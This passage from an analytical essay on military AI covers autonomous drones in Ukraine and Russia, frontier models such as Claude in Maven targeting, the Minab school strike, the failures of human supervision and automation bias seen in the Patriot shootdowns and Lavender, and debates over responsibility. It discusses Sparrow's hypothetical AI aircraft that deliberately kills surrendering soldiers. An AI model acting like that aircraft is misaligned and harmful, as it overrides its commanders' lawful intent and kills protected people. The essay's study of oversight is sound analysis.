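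Ukrainian companies have automated other parts of the attack. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, an interceptor drone that shot down a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, automated 95 percent of the engagement and left the operator one click. The 95 percent is the share of the work the machine did, not its accuracy. The task is also easy compared with others in this war, because few things in the sky over Kharkiv resemble a Shahed.

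Ukraine's defence ministry says that in long-range strikes, operators fly a drone to a designated area, where onboard computers take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). "Targeting" could mean that the computer steers to a building planners chose, or that it chooses a building itself on arrival. The first is more likely for most flights, because a Russian security source cited by Janes said in September 2026 that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes to their targets.

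### Drones that choose for themselves

In March 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine and wrote that people still made the decisions to attack. Later reports show that this was not quite true even then, and it is now out of date.

In 2024, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The test became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, says the drones killed two Russian soldiers in a one-off test. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final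 stage of an attack.

The test shows that such drones can find and kill people. It provides almost no evidence that they can choose targets correctly, because their instructions were to treat everything in the area as a target. They could have made a mistake only if a civilian, a wounded soldier or somebody trying to surrender had been there, and the public account contains no mention of anyone checking for such people beforehand. The whole account also comes from one manufacturer, which wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

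Russia may have gone further by 2025. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert who reported that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones of a new type each day, in test groups of two to six. These drones reportedly detect, classify and select targets themselves, then strike without an operator's authorisation. Ukraine was testing a larger drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to the government, can find and strike targets autonomously. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous or effective these systems really were.

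Some weapons reported as autonomous have only limited autonomy. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) describes drones that chose the timing and method of an attack. A group of drones can do that after an officer has picked the trench to attack, and the officer still makes the decision that matters most for civilians.

The best-documented case is a strike in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas in the wreckage of Russian drones in the city. They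 could read the stored terrain pictures and the code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but that the published article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

Nobody could have called this drone back, so the human was out of the loop. It is less clear whether the drone selected its target, because the Pentagon's definitions allow two readings. The target could be the petrol station, which a person selected, leaving the drone to choose only where to aim, or it could be a propane tank, which the drone selected itself.

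People decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone then failed to reach it, so it would also be a mistake to treat the deaths as a failure of target recognition. Even very accurate recognition of propane tanks would not have made the attack more lawful. The case is good evidence that such weapons are in use, but it provides very little evidence of how well they select targets.

Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems, as its former defence minister told Kramer. One drone in regular use, the Bumblebee, could probably work that way. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the drone, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, can pick a target from a stored database, lock on and attack with or without a pilot. Most Ukrainian manufacturers are more cautious. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final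 decision to an operator, and Matviyuk's reason was to avoid hitting civilians.

Bondar explains why that caution is sensible. Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of video, but most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but at the time of Bondar's interview with The Kyiv Independent, nobody had worked out how to make it tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Telling a tank from a person may be nearly enough for the drone in the valley, but a drone that hunts infantry would need to make the finer distinctions.

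### General-purpose models in the headquarters

None of these drones needs a frontier AI model. Such models enter the targeting cycle earlier, when staff decide what to attack.

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools alongside its own staff in a series of experiments called DASH. The tools proposed courses of action faster than people did, but some of the plans would not have worked. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The general in charge expected later versions to make fewer errors but wanted a human to check the plans for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports that officials were enthusiastic about the experiments, even though the algorithms still proposed some bad or nonsensical options.

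These errors bear on weapons only indirectly. If a planner proposes the wrong sensor, the mission may fail without harming a civilian. But if the same planner chose the valley, the target class or the time limit for an autonomous drone, a subtle mistake would carry over into the attack, even if the drone had passed all its own tests. Similarly, a model's decision to escalate a simulated crisis in a war game is relevant to its use as an adviser, or as a planner with authority to launch weapons, but not to whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor.

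Air Force Times reports that Maven already uses Claude, a frontier model, to help rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. To test the legal work, the army could give the model and a group of military lawyers the same cases and change one fact at a time. For example, the assessment should change when a school opens next to a barracks. The test would need plenty of cases in which the right answer is not to attack, because a model that writes a persuasive justification for every strike would do well on the lawful ones.

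The attack on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows why the army should test the targeting information as well as the software. A Tomahawk missile hit the school and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had prepared the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and former officials blamed people, not AI. If that is correct, the missile probably hit what somebody had chosen. Cummings was willing to certify this type of weapon against fixed objects on good maps, but testing the missile's accuracy would not have revealed the apparent failure to keep the information up to date.

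Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, expects AI agents to take over more of this work. An agent could combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports, detect that they give different numbers of trucks, and send another sensor to look. Davidovic argues that such an agent leaves people little real judgment to exercise, because it decides what evidence to gather and how to interpret it before anyone sees the result. The argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. To measure how often an agent like this misleads its users, testers need to know what evidence it left out as well as what it reported. They can know this in an exercise where the organisers placed every truck, but hardly ever in a war.

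### What armies have not published

There is fairly good evidence on how well autonomous weapons hit a chosen object, but almost none on how well they choose the right one. Neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published a false positive rate for any drone that selects its own targets. CSIS describes the Ukrainian validation set in detail but gives no scores from it. It does give a false positive rate of 1.6 percent for the network of microphones, but doesn't explain whether that means 1.6 percent of alerts or of all the sounds the microphones pick up. The difference is large because they pick up cars and birds all day.

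The Pentagon has not published a newer comparison of Maven with soldiers, or any figures on how often Claude's rankings and legal drafts are wrong. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Armies have good reasons to keep some results secret, but this also prevents outsiders from knowing whether anybody has done the tests.

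Combat alone will not fill this gap, because a drone without a radio link destroys the record of what it saw and why it attacked when it explodes. At Bakhmut, people had to work out the results afterwards by observing from above. An army that wanted to learn from autonomous attacks would have to send a second aircraft to film them, or have each drone transmit its last pictures whenever jamming allowed. It would also need to record the vehicles that each drone saw but did not attack.

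## Check what a human supervisor adds

Because outsiders don't know how often targeting software picks the wrong object, many people want a human to approve or watch each attack. Whether this makes attacks safer depends on how many of the software's mistakes that person catches. Targeting would be less reliable without a supervisor who catches most of them, but no less reliable without one who approves everything.

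Suppose a share *e* of the software's recommendations is wrong, and the supervisor rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the correct ones. The share of approved attacks that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

If 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and the supervisor rejects 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the correct ones, 2.3 percent of the approved attacks are wrong. If the supervisor rejects only 20 percent of the wrong recommendations, that figure rises to 8.6 percent. If the supervisor rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, it stays at 10 percent, as it would if the army cancelled attacks at random.

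An army can measure *c* and *r* in exercises by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong with ordinary ones. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

### What useful supervision requires

A supervisor needs enough time to examine each target, information that doesn't come from the software, the authority to stop the attack, and a workload light enough that they can think.

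Time is the easiest of these to calculate. If software produces 60 recommendations an hour, one officer working without breaks has a minute for each. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the 60 are wrong, that a one-minute look catches 20 percent of mistakes, and that a five-minute check, with a recent photograph and a call to another unit, catches 80 percent.

| Arrangement | Recommendations reviewed per hour | Wrong ones approved per hour |
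|---|---|---|
| One officer, one minute each | 60 | 4.8 |
| Five officers, five minutes each | 60 | 1.2 |
| One officer, five minutes each, no attack without a check | 12 | 0.24 |

Faster software therefore doesn't increase the number of properly checked targets unless the army also adds reviewers. If it keeps a single officer, it has to accept 12 reviewed targets an hour and let the other 48 wait.

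More time doesn't help if the officer looks only at the picture that misled the software. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that people who double-check AI will catch every mistake, partly because a model may draw on thousands of pieces of data. An officer can't review all of that, but can look for one piece of independent evidence that would rule the target out, such as a photograph taken that morning.

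A supervisor needs authority in practice as well as under the rules. The image analysts in the Uruzgan case could report that they had seen children, but could do no more than that. A supervisor whose commander criticises every delay may also have less authority than the rules give them.

Workload matters most for a person on the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless that person acts. Suppose one operator supervises ten of the valley drones. Each makes one dive at a random moment in its fifteen-minute flight, and the operator has 18 seconds to call it off. In about 31 percent of the dives, those 18 seconds will overlap with another drone's dive, compared with 4 percent if the operator supervises only two drones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that short decision times and trust in machines turn this kind of supervision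 into rubber-stamping. That is plausible for a swarm, but an operator with one drone and a clear picture can supervise much more effectively.

### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, even when they have time. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead people to miss events the machine fails to report, or to act on a recommendation that other evidence contradicts.

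In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues showed participants in a simulated drone mission a rapid series of pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one picture again without its mark, decided whether it showed enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and chose whether to fire. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent after it.

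The participants were not soldiers, and they had nothing to check the advice against. Someone who has only glimpsed a picture may reasonably defer to an adviser who seems to have seen it better. The experiment is therefore good evidence about supervisors who lack independent information, but weaker evidence about supervisors who have it.

People's familiarity with AI also affects how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse at supervising if it taught them what the software does well but not where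 it fails.

Extensive training doesn't eliminate automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that system interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. A bad display can also lead people to overlook correct information, as on the Vincennes. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that the ship's display did not show whether the airliner's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on scratch pads during a battle. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator.

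### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The jet was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, after a mission over Iraq. The computer's criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's transponder had probably lost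 power and its crew didn't know. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted type of challenge because nobody had loaded the codes.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired at the Tornado and killed both men aboard. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigators found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service (2004).

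Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the battery, and nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that units kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready status.

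On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for the ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, which was on a bombing run near Karbala, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

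The first crew had authority and a little time, but almost no information except the computer's. In the second case, the safeguard gave the person using it a moment to judge, but that person either hadn't known or had forgotten that making the launchers ready would fire them. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because both crews had done what the army had taught them.

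Earlier choices had made such mistakes likely. The army's tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that this information did not reach operator training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that operators' skills at following aircraft had "atrophied" after twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on the developers, who did not test whether operators could cope until it was too late to change the design.

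The base rate of real threats was also very low. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two wrongful shootdowns are about one for every 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights never came near a battery. But American units fired at only eleven targets, so those two mistakes were 18 percent of their engagements. The other nine engagements destroyed real missiles, and the official review, as quoted by SpaceNews, described Patriot's missile defence as a "substantial success".

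The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came after that, but Hawley observes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

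Hawley doesn't conclude that a person should approve every shot, because a large missile attack would overwhelm human operators and defending against one needs a high level of automation. But Hawley also thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to monitor a complex automated system reliably. The general who requested the army's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An army that relies on such a monitor to make an unreliable weapon safe has probably overestimated how safe the combination is. The army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

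### What is alleged about Lavender

Patriot crews had seconds or minutes to decide because a missile might be about to hit them. People who review lists of suspected fighters usually have longer, unless their commanders want results quickly. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) reviews three systems that Israel reportedly used in the war in Gaza after October 2023, called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. The dispute over human review is mainly about Lavender.

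In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. According to the magazines, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

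The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Neither side has published records showing how long reviewers took or how often they rejected a name.

If the officers' figures are right, the review could have caught very few mistakes. A 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people among 37,000, and checking that a target is male would clear hardly any of the men among them. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take about 3,080 hours, which twenty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in less than three weeks. So if the short reviews happened, commanders probably chose speed over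 checking, and a shortage of people would be a poor excuse.

### The school in Minab

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on a Saturday morning, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. About 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Published death tolls vary. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the total at more than 170 people, most of them students.

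The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The school had once been part of the base, but by 2016 a wall separated them. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that satellite pictures showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school had its own website.

Reports identify several points at which someone could have noticed that the intelligence was outdated. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.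 Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

AI's role is less clear. Senior officials said the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting the targets. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school, and no public answer has settled the question.

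Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, The Next Web reported. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare old satellite pictures with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

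Minab is therefore a clear case of supervision without independent information. A person could have approved the strike carefully and still relied on the same old record. Maven can search for civilian sites around a target, but the user chooses the radius and the data, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the no-strike list can itself be out of date. If the list doesn't include the school, repeating the check won't reveal the omission.

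Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned the bad intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence. People chose the speed, so they can still be blamed. The public evidence for the argument is mixed. The missed note had existed for years, so a few more days of planning might not have uncovered it. The ignored warnings fit the argument better, because somebody had apparently asked for the check that would have revealed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using such old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

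### How fast people can check

The Pentagon presents the speed as an achievement. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson believes this is eroding the ability to cross-check. She also cautions, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that AI may not be the reason American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Armies have long prepared target lists before wars.

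At five minutes per target, reviewing 5,000 targets a day takes about 417 hours, which would occupy 52 people for a full eight-hour shift. Reviewing 1,000 would occupy about ten. A large headquarters could manage either, so the number of targets alone doesn't prove that anybody skipped the checks. We would also need to know how many reviewers there were, what they could see and how often they rejected a target. The Pentagon has not published this information.

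American commanders answer criticism by pointing to who makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans do, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. That distinction is about who has authority, but a person with full authority can still approve an attack on a school if their map is outdated.

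Human supervision was a central issue at a hearing on military AI held on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

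Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican are sponsoring the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill from July 2026. They want humans to make the final decision to use lethal force, and commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This is better than requiring approval alone, because it gives the supervisor something to compare. But it might not have saved the school in Minab. An old military database would have counted as a source that doesn't use AI, and the rule would not have applied if people had put the building on the list themselves. Requiring a recent second source would have been more useful there. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on basing any targeting decision on AI until states agree on rules, which would slow targeting but leave outdated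 human lists in use.

### Moving the judgment to before launch

If people are poor monitors in the last minute, an army could concentrate human judgment earlier, as Cummings's certification does. This conflicts with the usual understanding of "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real influence over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

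Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the older idea assumes simple machines and encourages micromanagement. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", modelled on the mission command used by many Western armies. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. The commander also sets rules and constraints, assigns responsibilities and monitors progress.

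For the drone in the valley, the purpose might be to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge before dark. The constraints come from the drone's specification. A commander and a lawyer can debate the purpose and constraints for an hour, using recent images, while no drone is attacking. They can judge much better in these conditions than the Patriot crew could in a single minute, and jamming can't interrupt them.

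But mission command works with people because they understand the purpose as well as the orders. If another bridge collapsed and refugees started using the valley road, or if the enemy abandoned the tanks, a lieutenant would realise that the orders no longer fit and would stop or ask for new ones. The drone would abort only if the change triggered a condition that somebody had written down. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can follow some principles of mission command only in some contexts. The commander's duty to monitor progress also requires a working communications link, which is missing in the situations where armies most want autonomous weapons.

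Minab shows what can happen when early judgments go out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change to civilian use each year. If planners last checked 1,000 buildings ten years ago, about 183 would now be wrongly listed, compared with fewer than two if they had checked a month ago.

An army that has people judge targets in advance therefore needs a time limit on each judgment, and software can enforce it by refusing to launch when the last observation is too old. The drone's specification already requires launch within thirty minutes of the last look at the valley. A limit of days might be justified for a bunker, while a building beside a school might require a new photograph on the morning of the attack. A time limit checked at launch still does not protect against changes during a long flight.

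## Ask whether reliability is enough

An autonomous drone might one day pass all the tests described so far and hit fewer civilians than any crew the army could send instead. Some critics would still want an officer to decide whether to kill. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) asked whether it is wrong in principle for a machine to make that decision. If it is, he argued, nothing can justify deploying such weapons, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate" (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013).

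It helps to ask how strong each objection would be if engineers cut a weapon's rate of wrongful attacks from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. An objection about mistakes would lose most of its force.

### Judgement in close combat

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers saw movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the Rangers fired at the wrong place and wounded two of their own men, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet.

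Ramos thinks software might have helped by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, but he does not want it to make the decision. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A person at an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers work out what people intend from context and behaviour, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to change that. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in other places with little clutter.

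The firefight is awkward evidence for this view. Ramos had plenty of judgement and three sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. A machine with the same information might well have fired too, but the story doesn't show that a person would do better. Ramos did, however, immediately tell his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which a machine could not have done. Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier hardly applies to Ramos, who begins with his own mistake.

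Ramos combines a claim about how computers work with a prediction about how well they will perform, but computers may make fewer mistakes than soldiers without understanding anything. An army could test the prediction by filming street scenes in which the organisers know what everyone is doing and some actors try to deceive the viewer. It could then show the recordings to software and to experienced infantry. If the software did better than the infantry on scenes that were new to it, Ramos's prediction would be wrong even if his account of computers were right. For now the prediction looks sound, because the software in Ukraine's drones could not tell a soldier from a civilian when Bondar described it.

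Testing can't settle every kind of judgement, though. The organisers of a trial can know whether the person at the window has a rifle, but they can't look up whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) contrasts war with chess, which has a fixed board, precise rules and a finite set of moves. What counts as proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in the battle, and people keep reinterpreting the principle of proportionality as war changes.

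Miller also argues that moral properties, such as innocence, do not reduce to physical ones, so a machine can follow only a non-moral substitute, such as a rule to shoot armed bipeds in light blue uniforms if no other bipeds are close by. Miller doubts that anyone will find substitutes that reliably match the judgement of competent commanders. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a legal version of this argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He bases his case for a ban on human rights and humanitarian law, and argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement.

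One reply is that soldiers use substitutes too. Infantry shoot at people with uniforms and rifles without knowing anything about their moral innocence. Software can also now do more than apply rules written in advance. In an example from Davidovic, a commander tells an AI agent in ordinary language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent could notice that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and estimate which truck it was. This is a proposed use and not a test result, but critics used to say machines could not make this kind of inference. Davidovic doesn't find it reassuring, because as such agents get better at interpreting evidence, people are left with less interpreting to do.

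The best reply is that the commander can judge proportionality before launch. That works for the drone in the valley, which makes a short attack on a single kind of target, but not for a machine clearing a street, where the balance between civilian harm and military advantage may change at every door. Ramos's distinction between cluttered and uncluttered places therefore still matters, even if software learns to tell laundry from a rifle. The rest of the argument depends on error rates that will probably fall. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that rapid progress is a problem for any ban based on what technology can do today.

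### Sparrow's robot war criminal

A more famous objection is about blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It registers that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because their deaths would frighten others. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

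If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, the programmers might be to blame. But they may have warned the army that this could happen, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices depend on that experience as well as on its programming. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

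The commander also accepted a risk, like a gunner who knows that a shell may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls those choices, until it becomes unfair to punish the commander for them.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that a victim's family could take seriously. If a machine could suffer like that, it would be a moral person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Armies would then lose their main reason for sending machines.

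Child soldiers present a similar difficulty. They act for themselves, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do, but they are too young to bear full responsibility for it. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. Using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Somebody must be able to take responsibility for the deaths because this is the least respect an army owes its enemies, and because bereaved families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. Courts also couldn't prosecute war crimes if nobody could be held responsible.

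Sparrow's own concession about unpredictable weapons excludes the drone in the valley from his argument. The drone has no reasons for attacking, does not revise its goals and cannot decide to kill prisoners to save money. If it hits a tractor, its commander could have considered that kind of failure beforehand. *Killer Robots* is about machines with something like beliefs and desires. Image recognisers are far from having these, though an AI agent that sets its own intermediate goals during a campaign would be a harder case.

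*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects even to the harder case, arguing that Sparrow's idea of the weapon is incoherent because the machine must be enough of a decision-maker to relieve the commander of responsibility but not enough of one to bear any itself. Sparrow would answer that children are decision-makers of exactly this kind. The comparison only partly succeeds, because most people would blame an officer who armed a child for everything the child then did.

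### How a commander stays responsible

In the most detailed reply, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) argues that no present weapon decides anything. For Wood, a weapon executes a process, and what matters is whether that process extends the will of the person who started it. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends a weapon that detects heavy vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibrations. The weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so the soldier sends it at night, when few bulldozers are out. If it hits one anyway, the soldier took that risk knowingly and is responsible, as a soldier would be after throwing a grenade into a building that might contain civilians.

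This reply holds only if the soldier understands the weapon well enough to foresee what it may do. Wood also assumes that armies are trying to obey the law, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since nobody could have foreseen what they would learn. Miller is more lenient about learning, and thinks a weapon might still be under enough control if it learned only between missions, carried a small charge and flew a short distance over trenches that civilians left long ago.

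Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon has to think in advance about the place, the time and who might be there. An officer who is given a list of recommendations may, because of automation bias, give up that judgement while still approving every attack. Sparrow made a similar point about fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot. Keeping a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that anybody is responsible in more than name. The American investigators disciplined nobody over the British Tornado, although a Patriot crew had decided to fire.

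Other writers spread the responsibility more widely. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places it in the military chain of command. Miller includes politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable, as well as designers, manufacturers and operators who knew. But if many people each bear a little responsibility, they may all escape punishment.

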